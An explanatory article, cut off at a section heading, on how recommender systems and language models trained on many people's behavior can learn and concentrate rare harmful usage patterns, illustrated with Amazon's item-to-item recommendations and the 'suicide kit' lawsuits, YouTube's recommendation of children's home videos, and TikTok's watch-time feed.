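# How models trained on population behavior amplify rare harmful usage patterns

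## How a model trained on many people's behavior treats a small group

A recommender system picks what each person sees next in a shop, a video app or a social feed. A language model writes text by predicting how a passage continues. Both learn from records of what very large numbers of people have bought, watched, written and rated. Those records include the habits of small groups, and some of those habits are harmful. For example, members of a forum may encourage one another's eating disorders, or a few adults may use a social app to look for children to exploit. Each of these is a rare harmful pattern, meaning behavior that appears in a small share of users or documents and harms the people who take it up or the people it targets.

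A model can learn such a pattern without anyone intending it. Whether the model passes it on, and to whom, depends heavily on what its training rewards and on how distinctive the group's habits are.

### Three routes into a model

The oldest route is collaborative filtering, which recommends items to a person based on the behavior of people with similar histories, without analyzing the items themselves. Amazon ran an early version in the late 1990s, "customers who bought this also bought that". In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains that most large feeds still work this way, by estimating how users like this one engaged with posts like this one. Users count as similar if they engaged with similar posts, and posts count as similar if similar users engaged with them. Most platforms also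 analyze the posts themselves to some extent, which matters most for new posts that nobody has reacted to yet. According to xAI's *X algorithm* (2026), the social network X uses a learned search to find posts from accounts the user does not follow. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, then ranks them together with posts from accounts the user follows.

These systems optimize engagement, a score built from moment-to-moment actions such as clicks, likes and minutes watched. Engagement is practical to optimize because every post shown produces feedback at once, whereas nobody can measure what a single post does to a person over a year. In New Mexico's case against Meta over harm to young users, the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) records Narayanan's testimony that the same algorithms could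 pursue educational or well-being goals. It also cites an internal Meta presentation from June 2023 that described ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

Language models take in behavior as text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word in a passage, and training adjusts it so that the word that really came next becomes more probable. Image generators learn to reproduce pictures from a similarly vast collection. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) classes the pretraining of language models as distribution estimation: the target is a model whose output has the same frequencies as the writing it learned from. Those frequencies depend on context, though. A phrase that hardly ever occurs in the whole collection may be the usual reply on one forum, and a prompt written in that forum's idiom makes the reply likely.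 (A model can also retain particular rare passages outright, which researchers call memorization.)

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. When the examples are written replies, the objective stays the same as in pretraining and only the mix of data changes. That change can make a few bad documents a much larger share of the training data. A hundred bad documents are a tiny fraction of billions of web pages but 1% of a fine-tuning set of ten thousand.

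Developers also train chatbots on ratings, which has a different objective. They collect people's judgments of which replies are better, fit a reward model to predict those judgments, and train the chatbot toward replies that score well. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the judge as either a human or a small model trained to predict human taste. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer a comforting reply to a distressed message and 40 prefer one that challenges the writer. A model that only imitated those preferences would comfort the writer about 60% of the time, while one that only maximized the reward would do so every time. In practice, as *Express Your Doubts* notes, developers add a penalty for straying too far from the pretrained model, so the actual rate falls somewhere in between.

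*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) treats the reward as a hidden function that developers infer from noisy and possibly differing preferences. If a reply pleases most raters and harms a few, those few have little weight in that function. When the scores come from a chatbot's own users, the method is called reinforcement learning from user feedback, and it trains the chatbot to produce replies that users rate highly.

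### Why a small group can be easy to learn

Recommenders and language models both turn what they handle into embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that places a user, item or text near others that behave alike. In one common kind of recommender, each user *u* has a list *e*ᵤ and each item *i* has a list *e*ᵢ, and the predicted interest of the user in the item is their inner product:

*s*(*u*, *i*) = *e*ᵤ · *e*ᵢ

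That is, the program multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. Each training step takes an item *i* that the user chose and an item *j* that the user did not, and slightly adjusts the numbers so that *s*(*u*, *i*) rises above *s*(*u*, *j*). Over millions of adjustments, users who chose the same items move closer together, and so do items with the same audience. These groups form without labels, and the program does not distinguish a group of jazz lovers from a group of people who are starving themselves.

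A small group can form its own cluster in the model if its members behave consistently. If 5,000 users keep returning to the same 300 posts, which hardly anyone else opens, nearly all their clicks lead the model to place those users and posts close together. Five thousand people with ordinary, mixed tastes form no cluster of their own because their clicks pull in many directions. Unusual habits also make a group easier to distinguish, because a click on a post that everybody opens gives the model little information about the user.

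Tang, Huang and Sang (2025), in *Mitigating Filter Bubble from the Perspective of Community Detection*, measured the effect on harmless data. They took records of which users had interacted with which items and used an algorithm to divide this network into communities, with many links inside each and few between them. In Gowalla, a dataset of check-ins at places, 78% of the items in users' histories came from their own community, compared with 90% of the items in their top 20 recommendations. When they plotted the embeddings of a recommender trained on Amazon book data, users and items from the same community clustered together.

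The shift was uneven. Users with the widest-ranging histories were recommended slightly more items from outside their community than they had chosen. The larger the share of a user's history that came from one community, the more the recommendations increased that share, except among users whose share was already so high that it had little room to rise. Tang and colleagues expect the effect to grow through the feedback loop, in which recommendations shape behavior and that behavior becomes the next training data. That is plausible, but the 78% and 90% figures come from comparing one set of histories with one set of recommendations, so they cannot show growth over time.

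Eating-disorder communities seem to fit this pattern. *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse* (Lee, 2024) describes a University of Southern California analysis of millions of posts on X. The analysis found clusters in which tens of thousands of users replied to and reshared one another but interacted little with anyone outside. This is evidence about who interacts with whom, but it doesn't show how X's recommender used those interactions.

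A recommender can also fail to learn a small group at all. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) reports that, on data from the book site Goodreads, a baseline recommender mostly offered popular titles to readers who would have preferred niche ones. A model with limited capacity learns the patterns that account for the most records and misses those of a sufficiently small group. Personalization does not necessarily favor troubling material, either. In *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025), the personalized recommender amplified such material the least of those compared. A tight cluster makes a group learnable, but researchers have to measure whether a given system has learned it.

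### What an average hides

The usual measure is prevalence, the share of all items shown, documents or outputs that are of a given kind. Platform staff estimate it by taking a random sample of what people saw and checking how much of it broke the rules. Meta's *Q3 2022 Integrity and Safety Reports* (2022) calls prevalence the best answer to "How safe is the platform?" because it measures how likely someone is to see violating content that the company missed.

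The word "someone" is misleading because Meta's figure is an overall rate, meaning prevalence across all users. A conditional rate is prevalence for one group of users or one kind of prompt, and the two can differ greatly. In an invented example, a platform has 1,000,000 users, who each see 1,000 items in a month. Half a percent of the users belong to a group whose feed is 10% harmful, while the feed for everyone else is 0.05% harmful.

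| | Users | Items seen | Harmful items seen | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The group | 5,000 | 5,000,000 | 500,000 | 10% |
| Everyone else | 995,000 | 995,000,000 | 497,500 | 0.05% |
| All users | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 997,500 | about 0.1% |

The overall rate is about 0.1%, but the group's rate is 200 times that of other users, so half a percent of the users receive about half of all the harmful views. The platform would publish the same 0.1% if harmful views were spread evenly, with every user seeing one harmful item a month.

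Changes in the overall rate can mislead in the same way. If the platform halves the rate for everyone else but leaves the group's rate unchanged, the overall rate falls by a quarter while each member of the group still sees 100 harmful items a month. If the group's rate rises from 10% to 12%, each member sees 20 more harmful items a month, but the overall rate rises only from 0.10% to 0.11%, and a report that rounds to one decimal place would show no change. The example also assumes that everyone views the same number of items. If the group's members saw twice as many items as other users, they would receive two thirds of the harmful views instead of half.

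Real exposure is often this lopsided, at least in the areas that researchers have studied most. Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024), in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, cite a study in which 6.3% of YouTube users accounted for 79.8% of exposure to extremist channels in the second half of 2020. Their review covers false and extremist content and excludes mental health, so although the same arithmetic applies to self-harm material, the percentages do not carry over.

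Platforms could publish conditional rates. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that already breaks prevalence down by region, part of the app and age of content, and a breakdown by type of user needs only one more column. Severity is harder to add. In *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook defined the total impact of bad content as the number of views multiplied by the impact of each view, and conceded that only the views are easy to count. View counts don't distinguish a viewer who is bored by a post about extreme dieting from one whose recovery it may set back by months.

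An overall rate also depends on what the platform counts as a violation. *Social Media Harm Abatement* (2025) notes that user surveys and outside checks often suggest more harm than platforms' own metrics do, partly because the metrics follow written policy, which borderline posts don't violate. In August 2026, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court similarly found Meta's published prevalence reports insufficient to disclose the risks to young users. It cited expert testimony that the reports assess the company's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are.

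### Reproducing, concentrating and spreading

Amplification is the share of a kind of content in a model's output divided by its share in a stated baseline, so the result can depend heavily on which baseline is chosen. Suppose that harmful posts make up 0.1% of uploads on the invented platform. Measured against uploads, amplification is about 1 across all users, which looks harmless, but it is 100 for the group and 0.5 for everyone else. Now suppose that 8% of what the group's members looked up themselves was harmful. Measured against those choices, amplification in the group's same feed is 1.25.

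People use "amplification" for at least three different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. In one of these, a model reproduces a pattern at its natural rate, which is what pretraining aims for. By the definition above, this is not amplification, but it can still do harm, because a chatbot with a hundred million users will give many bad replies even if its rate of bad replies is very low.

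A model may instead concentrate the pattern on a few people, as the invented platform does. According to an internal Meta document from June 2019, now in the court record, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. This conditional rate can't establish amplification without the matching figure for ordinary adults, but it is the right kind of number to ask for, and no overall rate would have revealed it. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), an experiment that reduced people's exposure to toxic posts on a content-based platform, found the largest percentage drop among the users who had seen the most at the start. Changing a concentrated pattern may mainly affect the few people who were getting most of it.

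Spreading a pattern means showing it to people who did not seek it. Budak and colleagues doubt that algorithms spread much extremist material, which they say goes predominantly to people who have looked for it. There is some evidence that algorithms do spread potentially harmful mental-health material. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026) studied TikTok using audit accounts, which are test accounts that researchers run to record what a platform recommends. Accounts that avoided mental-health videos were still shown potentially harmful ones, at about half the rate of accounts that engaged with them. However, every session began with a search, so even the accounts that avoided these videos had given TikTok some information on which to base its recommendations.

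Real people, too, can be hard to sort into those who seek harmful content and those who don't. Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson (2026), in *Exploring Adults' Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online*, interviewed 30 adults for Ofcom, the British communications regulator. One had used a search engine to read about eating disorders out of worry for their child, and later came across TikTok videos that encouraged eating disorders. Others had searched for harmful material during a crisis and stopped, but said their feeds kept showing it. The researchers did not check the participants' own accounts of why posts appeared against how the platforms work, but they suggest that a feed can treat a search made in one bad week, or on someone else's behalf, as a sign of lasting interest.

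### The communities and the word "harmful"

Pro-eating-disorder communities are online groups whose members see an eating disorder as something to maintain or deepen. They trade advice on losing weight, post pictures of very thin bodies and compare their progress. Self-harm communities are looser, and mix accounts of distress with images of injuries and sometimes with instructions or encouragement. Recovery groups often use the same platforms as both, and sometimes the same threads. The study that Lee describes found that posts with eating-disorder tags often also had everyday diet and weight-loss tags, which gives a recommender a path from ordinary diet posts to eating-disorder posts and back.

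People join online eating disorder communities for understandable reasons. *Social interactions in online eating disorder communities* notes that many people with eating disorders hide their symptoms out of shame or fear of stigma, never seek treatment, and look for anonymous support online instead. Some adults interviewed for Ofcom used forums because therapy was scarce, and said that it helped. One described a recovery forum where other users had come to ask for tips on continuing the disorder.

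The support may also do harm. *Detrimental Effects of Online Pro–Eating Disorder Communities on Weight Loss* (Feldhege, Moessner and Bauer, 2021) followed 1,170 members of a Reddit forum over 15 months, until Reddit banned it. On average, both the members' reported weight and their target weight fell, and the more active members lost more. The paper describes the benefits of such forums as negligible compared with the risks, and cites earlier suggestions that members receive support on condition that they follow the group's unhealthy norms. The data are consistent with that view but don't prove it, because the study had no comparison group, the weights were self-reported, and people who were already determined to lose weight may well have posted more. The study also left out most of the forum's 5,372 users who reported their weight, usually because they had done so only once.

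This makes it hard to label individual posts "harmful", yet every rate in this field depends on someone doing so. The same account of a relapse can comfort one reader and instruct another. Some of the people Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson interviewed wanted no such posts in their feeds, but others did not want to filter out a friend who was posting them, because the friend might need help.

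## Amazon and YouTube: ordinary items linked by a small group's behavior

A rare harmful pattern can consist entirely of items that break no rules. Families suing Amazon allege that its product pages suggested, together, several products that in combination help a person die by suicide. In 2019, researchers found that YouTube recommended one home video of children after another to viewers of sexual material. Amazon sold each of the products openly, and a moderator who watched any one of the videos would probably have approved it. The behavior of the people who chose these items seems to have linked them. Amazon's published descriptions of its early method show how a few dozen people can create such a link.

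### How shared buyers become a suggestion

Matching each visitor with similar customers was too slow for Amazon, which had more than 29 million customers by 2003 and had to produce suggestions while a page loaded. *Amazon.com Recommendations* (Linden, Smith and York, 2003) describes item-to-item collaborative filtering, a method that compares products instead of customers.

A program does the slow part in advance. For each product, it goes through every customer who bought that product and notes everything else they bought. It turns the counts of shared buyers into a similarity score for each pair of products and saves the best matches in a table. When a visitor arrives, the program looks up the products in their purchase history or shopping cart, merges the lists of matches and shows the highest-scoring ones. Linden and colleagues compare the shopping-cart version to the impulse items at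 a supermarket checkout, except that Amazon picks them for each customer.

*Collaborative recommendations using item-to-item similarity mappings* (Linden, Jacobi and Benson, 2001), a patent that Amazon applied for in 1998, describes a program that needs only product identification numbers and purchase histories. According to the patent, older collaborative filtering worked badly for people with unusual tastes because it depended on finding other customers like them. Comparing products eases that problem. The 2003 paper reports good recommendations from as few as two or three items, so a customer with a new account and a couple of unusual purchases can get quite specific suggestions.

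The score determines which suggestions shoppers get. Amazon Science's *The history of Amazon's recommendation algorithm* explains that a score that only counted shared buyers would put a few bestsellers, such as Harry Potter books and trash bags, at the top of everyone's list. The score therefore has to correct for popularity.

Write *N* for the number of customers, *n*(A) and *n*(B) for the numbers who bought each product, and *n*(A, B) for the number who bought both. If buying one product had nothing to do with buying the other, about *n*(A) × *n*(B) / *N* customers would have bought both by chance. Lift is the actual number divided by that expected number:

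lift(A, B) = *N* × *n*(A, B) / (*n*(A) × *n*(B))

A lift of 1 means the two products are unrelated, and a lift of 10 means they share ten times as many buyers as chance would produce.

Cosine similarity, which the 2003 paper calls a common choice, treats each product as a long list with one entry per customer, and measures the angle between two such lists. If each entry is 1 for a customer who bought the product and 0 for one who didn't, the formula reduces to:

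cosine(A, B) = *n*(A, B) / √(*n*(A) × *n*(B))

This measure runs from 0, when no customer bought both items, to 1, when exactly the same customers bought each. Amazon Science describes a third measure, the probability that a buyer of A buys B minus the probability that the average customer buys B.

### Forty customers out of ten million

Suppose that a store has 10,000,000 customers and that 200 of them have bought item A. Three other items share some of those buyers.

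| | Item B | Item C | Item D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers | 50,000 | 2,000,000 | 200 |
| Shared with A | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Expected by chance | 1 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Lift | 40 | 1.5 | 2,500 |
| Cosine | 0.013 | 0.003 | 0.05 |
| Difference in probability | 19.5 points | 10 points | 5 points |

C ranks first by raw count, but its 60 shared buyers mean little because it is a bestseller that a fifth of all customers own. All three corrected scores rank B above C, so the 40 people who bought both A and B have changed what the store suggests to everyone who looks at A. B would overtake C with only 22 shared buyers if the store ranked by difference in probability, ten if it ranked by cosine, and two if it ranked by lift.

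Ten people's behavior is enough to put item D first on A's list when items are ranked by lift or cosine, but D comes last when they are ranked by difference in probability. A store that wants to surface obscure products will prefer a score that favors D, but that score also gives very small groups the most influence.

Lift is also a conditional rate divided by an overall rate. In the example, 20% of A's buyers own B, compared with 0.5% of all customers. A platform's prevalence report hides such gaps because it averages over the whole platform, while a recommender that ranks by lift puts the items with the largest relative gaps first.

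Amazon's engineers later found a flaw in their correction. People who buy a lot are more likely than others to have bought any given product, so A's buyers tend to be heavy buyers, who are more likely to have bought B even if B is unrelated to A. According to Amazon Science, the team fixed this by calculating the likelihood of buying B per purchase instead of per customer.

The effect can be large. If the store's average customer has made 20 purchases, about one purchase in 4,000 is item B. If A's buyers have made 200 purchases each, about ten of them would own B by chance, and 40 shared buyers would be only about four times the expected number. If they have made five purchases each, the expected number would be 0.25, and 40 would be 160 times that. The correction improved Amazon's recommendations considerably, but it also gives more weight to people who buy little else, who may include someone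 who opened an account for a single purchase.

### Minimum counts and what they cost

If two products would have one shared buyer on average by chance, they will have two or more about a quarter of the time. To limit such coincidences, the 1998 application sets minimums. It leaves out products with fewer than 15 buyers, deletes pairs with fewer than three customers in common, and gives a list of matches only to products that more than 30 customers have bought. It also counts each customer once per product, so that nobody can inflate the count by buying extra copies. Under those rules, three customers can create a link if the pair's score is high enough to reach the list, which the patent suggests cutting off at about 20 items.

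In the example, raising the minimum to 50 shared buyers would delete B and keep C, which is the less useful suggestion for nearly any customer. Linden and colleagues warn of a similar loss in their 2003 paper. If a program discards unpopular items to save time, those items never appear as recommendations, and customers who bought nothing else get no recommendations. People with rare hobbies or rare illnesses would lose the most. A store also can't use the number of shared buyers to distinguish 40 people who followed the advice of a suicide forum from 40 people who cook for a child with the same unusual allergy.

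Amazon has changed its recommenders a lot since these papers. It now considers brand preferences and when a customer is likely to need something again, and it has used neural networks to recommend films. The arithmetic shows how suggestions like those in the lawsuits could arise, but only Amazon's own counts could show whether those suggestions arose this way.

### The families' case against Amazon

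The families of four people who died by suicide in 2020 and 2021, aged between 17 and 27, sued Amazon in Washington State. All four had used a product they bought on its website. According to *Ruth Scott et al. v. Amazon.com, Inc* (Justice Whitener, 2026), the families allege that the product's pages recommended other items that would help someone carry out a suicide, under headings such as "Frequently bought together" and "Customers who viewed this item also viewed". They also allege that Amazon emailed advertisements for these items to people who had viewed the product, and deleted reviews in which bereaved relatives warned other customers.

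The families allege in their complaints that suicide forums had advised people to get at least one of the companion products. If so, that advice could explain the pairing. Ordinary buyers of a niche product have little else in common, but people who follow the same written instructions buy the same set of things, and lift and cosine are higher for items that are consistently bought together. A few dozen such customers would have been enough. According to Justice Mungia's concurring opinion, the families also allege that Amazon's search box offered to complete the product's name with a query about suicide. Search suggestions often come from what other people have typed, so the same group may have produced this one too.

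Other explanations are possible. The product has legitimate commercial uses, and customers who bought it for those uses may have bought some of the same companion products. Worried parents and reporters could also have contributed to a box based on views rather than purchases. No one outside Amazon knows how often the boxes appeared, or whether the people who died chose the companion products because of them. Those people may have already seen a list on a forum.

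The courts have so far considered only the narrower question of whether the families' lawsuits can proceed. Amazon asked for the cases to be dismissed before any evidence came in, a stage at which a judge must assume that everything the families allege is true. The trial court refused, but an appeals court sided with Amazon, citing an old line of cases holding that suicide breaks the chain of legal cause between a seller's negligence and a death. On February 19, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court unanimously reversed the appeals court. It held that suicide does not automatically rule out a claim under the state's product liability law, that Amazon has a duty to take reasonable care, and that a jury must decide whether these deaths were a foreseeable result of its sales.

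Amazon argued that there was no "principled basis for defining what frequency of misuse triggers the duty" to stop selling something, and that retailers would face liability after hearing of a single case. Whitener replied that Amazon was overstating what it means to let a lawsuit go ahead, and that the company could still raise misuse as a defense. Amazon's worry is reasonable for sales, since people can misuse nearly anything, but weaker for suggestions. Withdrawing a suggestion leaves the product on sale to anyone who looks for it, and Amazon's patent shows that the company was already choosing a minimum number of customers for a pairing to appear.

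Justice Steven González agreed with the result and wrote separately about the algorithm. He wrote that "algorithms are not neutral" and that Amazon had built this one to sell more products. He saw no difference between marketing the products together online and putting them together on a shop shelf. He thought a jury could find Amazon's conduct "not merely negligent but reckless or intentional" if the families prove their allegations.

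The shelf comparison, which is close to the supermarket checkout in Amazon's 2003 paper, describes what the customer sees well but fits less well for what the seller knows. Whoever stocks a shelf can see what is on it, but a program refills the similar-items table every week or every day, and no employee has to look at any particular pair. That difference would help Amazon if nobody had complained, but the families say that parents had been contacting its customer service since 2018 and that a letter from Congress followed. As the opinion describes them, those warnings were about the product, not the pairings, so the families may still have to show that someone at Amazon knew, or should have checked, what its pages displayed alongside the product.

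*WA Supreme Court rules lawsuit against Amazon ‘suicide kits’ can proceed* (Halverson, 2026) reports that Amazon disagreed with the ruling, offered its condolences, called customer safety a top priority and said that the product, "like many products", can be misused. Amazon had limited sales to business buyers in 2022 and tightened the restriction in November 2025. Washington's legislature also passed a law in 2025 that restricts sales to verified businesses. Between 2022 and the ruling, families filed at least ten lawsuits over deaths in 28 families.

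Related cases that courts had put on hold until this decision can now proceed, according to *Washington Supreme Court Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuit Against Amazon to Proceed* (2026), by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). EPIC, an advocacy group, filed a brief in the case arguing that a company that collects so much data about its customers cannot credibly claim it had no way of knowing when vulnerable people were looking at these products. On March 12, 2026, a federal appeals court allowed a similar suit to proceed, as EPIC's *In McCarthy v. Amazon, Ninth Circuit Allows “Suicide Kit” Lawsuits Against Amazon* (2026) reports. The next step in that suit is discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence.

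Neither ruling decided whether Amazon is liable. Discovery could still settle much of the factual dispute if it shows the counts behind each pairing, when each pairing appeared, and how many purchases began with a click on one.

### YouTube and the home videos

YouTube adopted a version of the same method. *YouTube uses Amazon's recommendation* (Linden, 2011) quotes YouTube's engineers, who combined a table of related videos with each user's record of videos watched, liked or saved. They noted that a view is a much noisier signal than a purchase, and that many interesting videos go from upload to viral within days. *Content-based Related Video Recommendations*, by Google researchers, explains that the traditional approach links two videos by counting how many people watched one right after the other. This method works well only when many people have watched both.

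By 2019 YouTube described its recommender as artificial intelligence that constantly learns which suggestions will keep people watching. It said recommendations drove 70% of views but did not explain how the system selected videos to recommend, so Jonas Kaiser, Yasodara Córdova and Adrian Rauchfleisch had to study it from the outside. They were researching YouTube's effects in Brazil, in work connected with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and the New York Times published their findings in June 2019.

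The researchers mapped where YouTube's recommendations lead by having a server open a video, follow the top recommendations, and repeat this thousands of times. They also followed recommendations between channels to check for noise in the video results. Starting from sexually themed videos, the server often reached videos that increasingly emphasized youth. YouTube then began to recommend home videos of young children, in what the article calls a near-endless stream. In one, a 10-year-old girl near Rio de Janeiro had filmed herself and a friend playing in a backyard pool. Her mother had thought nothing of the video until she saw that it had 400,000 views.

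According to the researchers, YouTube's system learned the grouping partly from users who were seeking out such images of children. That seems likely, but a home video starts with almost no viewers, and a method that counts shared viewers cannot link it to other videos until more people watch it. People with a sexual interest in children may have supplied those first views. In February 2019, *Wired* and other outlets reported that these people were using comments on children's videos to guide one another, much as the suicide forums allegedly guided people to products on Amazon. The system may also have matched new videos to older ones by their content, since YouTube could already identify videos of children automatically. The server's map cannot show which of these happened.

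The map also gives little indication of how many people took this route. The published account is little more precise than "often." It doesn't report what share of chains ended in children's videos or compare them with chains that started elsewhere. Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias* describes the dilemma for outside researchers. Watch histories donated by users mix what YouTube offered with what people chose. A server records the offers but has no preferences of its own, so it can't show what people would choose. The view counts fill part of this gap. Hundreds of thousands of people do not normally watch a stranger's child in a backyard pool, so a real audience was finding these videos somehow, though nobody can say what share of it came through recommendations.

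YouTube denied that it leads viewers toward more extreme material. Jennifer O'Connor, its product director for trust and safety, said it was not clear that the recommender "takes you in one direction or another", but that the company wanted to be more conservative when children were involved. After the Times contacted YouTube, the company removed several of the videos and left many others up. The recommendations immediately stopped linking some of the videos, which YouTube attributed to routine adjustments.

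YouTube announced a deliberate change in *An update on our efforts to protect minors and families* (2019). It said it would limit recommendations of videos showing minors in risky situations, even though the videos did not violate its policies, and that it had already done so for tens of millions of them. It had also improved its classifier, a program that identifies videos that may put minors at risk. In February it had disabled comments on many videos of children. The Berkman Klein Center's *On YouTube's Digital Playground* (2019) credits the researchers' discovery with prompting a formal response and a policy change.

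The researchers said that ending all recommendations of videos of children would prevent a recurrence. YouTube did not do this, arguing that it would hurt creators who depend on recommendations for their audience. The narrower policy lets most family channels keep that audience, but it relies on the classifier to recognize a risky situation, and the girl's mother had seen nothing wrong with her daughter's video.

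### Why checking each item misses the pattern

A content check evaluates each item on its own, so a home video gets the same result whether YouTube recommends it after another family's holiday film or after pornography. Greater accuracy doesn't help, because even a perfect check would pass an innocent video. A stricter check can break up the harmful grouping, but it also blocks the video for grandparents and classmates who would have enjoyed it. YouTube's 2019 policy reduces this problem by making it easier to limit a video's recommendations without making it easier to remove the video.

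Published prevalence figures have the same weakness. If nearly all of these children's videos complied with YouTube's rules, the share of views going to violating videos would have been about the same with or without the grouping. The figure would also miss the harm because prevalence measures what viewers see, and the people at risk here were the children in the videos. Some of the videos included links to the children's social media accounts.

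Platforms could check the links instead. A catalog of 3 million products has about 4.5 trillion possible pairs, but a table with 20 matches per product contains at most 60 million, which a program can manage. It is harder to tell the program which lawful products are dangerous together, and the warnings that the families describe concerned only one product. Even with a warning about one product, though, the company can simply turn off suggestions on that product's page and stop suggesting it on others, without working out which combinations are dangerous.

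The behavior that creates a harmful link can also help expose it. YouTube can see which video each viewer came from, and if most viewers of a child's home video come from sexual material, that is better evidence of a problem than anything in the video itself. EPIC's argument about Amazon's customer data follows the same logic. Such a check would not need a list of dangerous combinations, but it would work only after enough of these viewers had already found the child's video for the pattern to be noticeable.

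## TikTok: a feed that learns from watch time

TikTok's main feed, the For You page, starts with almost no information about what a new user wants to watch, whereas Amazon's product pages and YouTube's related videos start from something the person has already chosen to look at. A new TikTok user picks a few broad interests, such as comedy or fitness, and a full-screen video starts to play. Swiping up brings another video, and there is always a next one. The feed can show people a community's videos without their searching for the community or even knowing that it exists.

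TikTok's feed depends heavily on how people watch, which is an ambiguous signal. Someone may linger on a video because they enjoy it, because it upsets them, or because it concerns a habit they are trying to give up.

### From one video to the next

According to *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, a review by Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026), the feed's signals include deliberate actions, such as likes, comments and follows, and less deliberate ones, such as how long a person watches, whether they replay a video and how fast they swipe. The average video lasts about 30 seconds, so an hour of viewing gives TikTok more than a hundred reactions to learn from.

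TikTok keeps its exact ranking method secret, but a feed ranked by predicted watch time works roughly as follows. Suppose the program predicts that a user will watch a dance video for 8 seconds and a dieting video for 9. It shows the dieting video, and the user watches for 25 seconds. The program then moves the user's embedding closer to that video and to others with the same audience. Its prediction for similar videos rises to, say, 12 seconds, which puts more of them ahead of the dance videos. If the user had swiped away after 2 seconds, the prediction would have fallen.

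In a slower, parallel loop, the company adds every view to the records it uses to train later versions of the model. If members of a small group reliably watch a certain kind of video to the end, the model learns to recommend it to anyone with similar habits, including people who have never come across the group.

A feed can fill with dieting videos because the program detected an interest the user already had, or because the videos it showed increased that interest. Both produce a rising share of dieting videos, so an observer can't tell from the share alone whether the feed has changed the user.

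### A model in which tastes drift

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, studied the second possibility mathematically. Most of the team worked at Facebook. Their model is a recommender of the embedding kind, which gives each item a score *s* for each user. The program converts the score into a predicted probability that the user will like the item:

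*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*))

The program then picks an item at random, favoring those with high scores. A setting called *β* controls how strongly it favors them. When *β* is very large, the program always shows the top item.

The model's main assumption is that users lean a little further than the program predicts. They like items with positive scores slightly more than predicted, and items with negative scores slightly less:

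true probability − *p* = *γ* × *α* × *r*(*s*), where *r*(*s*) = 2.33 × *s* × *e*^(−*s*²)

Here *γ*, between 0 and 1, measures how impressionable the user is. The scaling factor *α*, which equals 1 − *p* for positive scores and *p* for negative ones, keeps the result a valid probability. The drift is largest for moderate scores and shrinks for extreme ones, since someone who already loves something can't come to like it much more.

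For a user with *γ* = 0.2, the program predicts a 62% chance of a like for an item with a score of 0.5, but the true chance is 69%. For an item with a score of −0.5, it predicts 38%, but the true chance is 31%. The program corrects for these errors by raising the first score and lowering the second. In the model, the user's taste depends on the score, so it becomes more extreme too, and the prediction error never fully disappears.

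Kalimeris and colleagues proved that, as long as the items vary enough, the numbers representing a user's preferences grow in overall magnitude at every step, so the predicted preferences get stronger. The only exception is a user with no preferences at all, and even a slight preference starts the growth.

The researchers then simulated 100,000 items, of which 1% represented rule-breaking content, and gave the users some initial liking for that content. The program became increasingly likely to show these users the rare items, even after the researchers cut them to 0.1% of the total. It first moved toward ordinary items that resembled the rare ones, which acted as a "bridge" to the rule-breaking items. If real feeds behave this way, removing 90% of harmful posts would greatly reduce their overall rate, but the most interested users might still see many of them.

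These results depend on the assumed drift, which Kalimeris and colleagues did not measure in real people. People also get bored or become alarmed at what they are watching. Because the simulated users liked the rare items from the start, the simulation shows how a feed could concentrate harmful material on interested users, but not how that material would spread to others.

A feedback loop can also work against a small group's tastes. *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2020) describes a simulation in which repeated recommendations reduced diversity and made different groups' profiles more alike. The effect was stronger for women, who were a minority in the data. That loop favored popular items, and in a test on film ratings and fan fiction, personalization likewise reduced sensitive content. We therefore can't predict from the mathematics which way TikTok's feed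 will push a given group.

### How quickly the feed adapts

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured the speed of the loop with 42 automated audit accounts in the summer of 2024. They gave each account an interest in gaming, food or both. A language model read each video's description and hashtags to decide whether it matched the account's interests. If the video matched, the account liked it, replayed it up to three times and followed its creator. Otherwise, the account moved on after watching 5–10% of the video. Most accounts ran for about a week and watched around 3,000 videos.

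On average, TikTok began to raise the share of matching videos after about 66 videos for the gaming accounts and 140 for the food accounts. Most accounts reached this point within 200 videos, or about an hour and a half of viewing. Over the whole run, 67% of the videos shown to the gaming accounts were about gaming, and 52% of those shown to the food accounts were about food. The share varied a lot between accounts, with food videos making up 37% of one food account's feed and 86% of another's.

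These accounts had fixed tastes, so none of the increase came from changing preferences. TikTok's program learned a preference and showed videos that matched it, so a feed can become two-thirds one topic even if what the user likes stays the same.

The amplification here is harder to measure because TikTok's bot detection removed the accounts meant to have no interests. Baumann and colleagues instead compared the remaining feeds with each other. Gaming videos made up about 3% of the food accounts' feeds, so amplification was about 20-fold relative to that baseline. The true figure is probably lower, because food videos had crowded out other topics, including gaming, from the baseline feeds.

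The 200-video figure doesn't apply to self-harm content. Baumann and colleagues picked gaming and food partly because they are common. If only one video in 2,000 concerned a topic, an account scrolling at random would typically go through about 2,000 videos before finding one, and until then the program would have no reaction to learn from. The accounts also sent unusually strong signals by liking, replaying and following every time.

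As the feeds filled with videos matching an account's interest, the videos shown had fewer likes. This suggests that a personalized feed shows more material that most people never see. Baumann and colleagues found that even in the more heavily amplified conditions, about a third of the average feed still lay outside the account's interests.

### What TikTok sent to people with eating disorders

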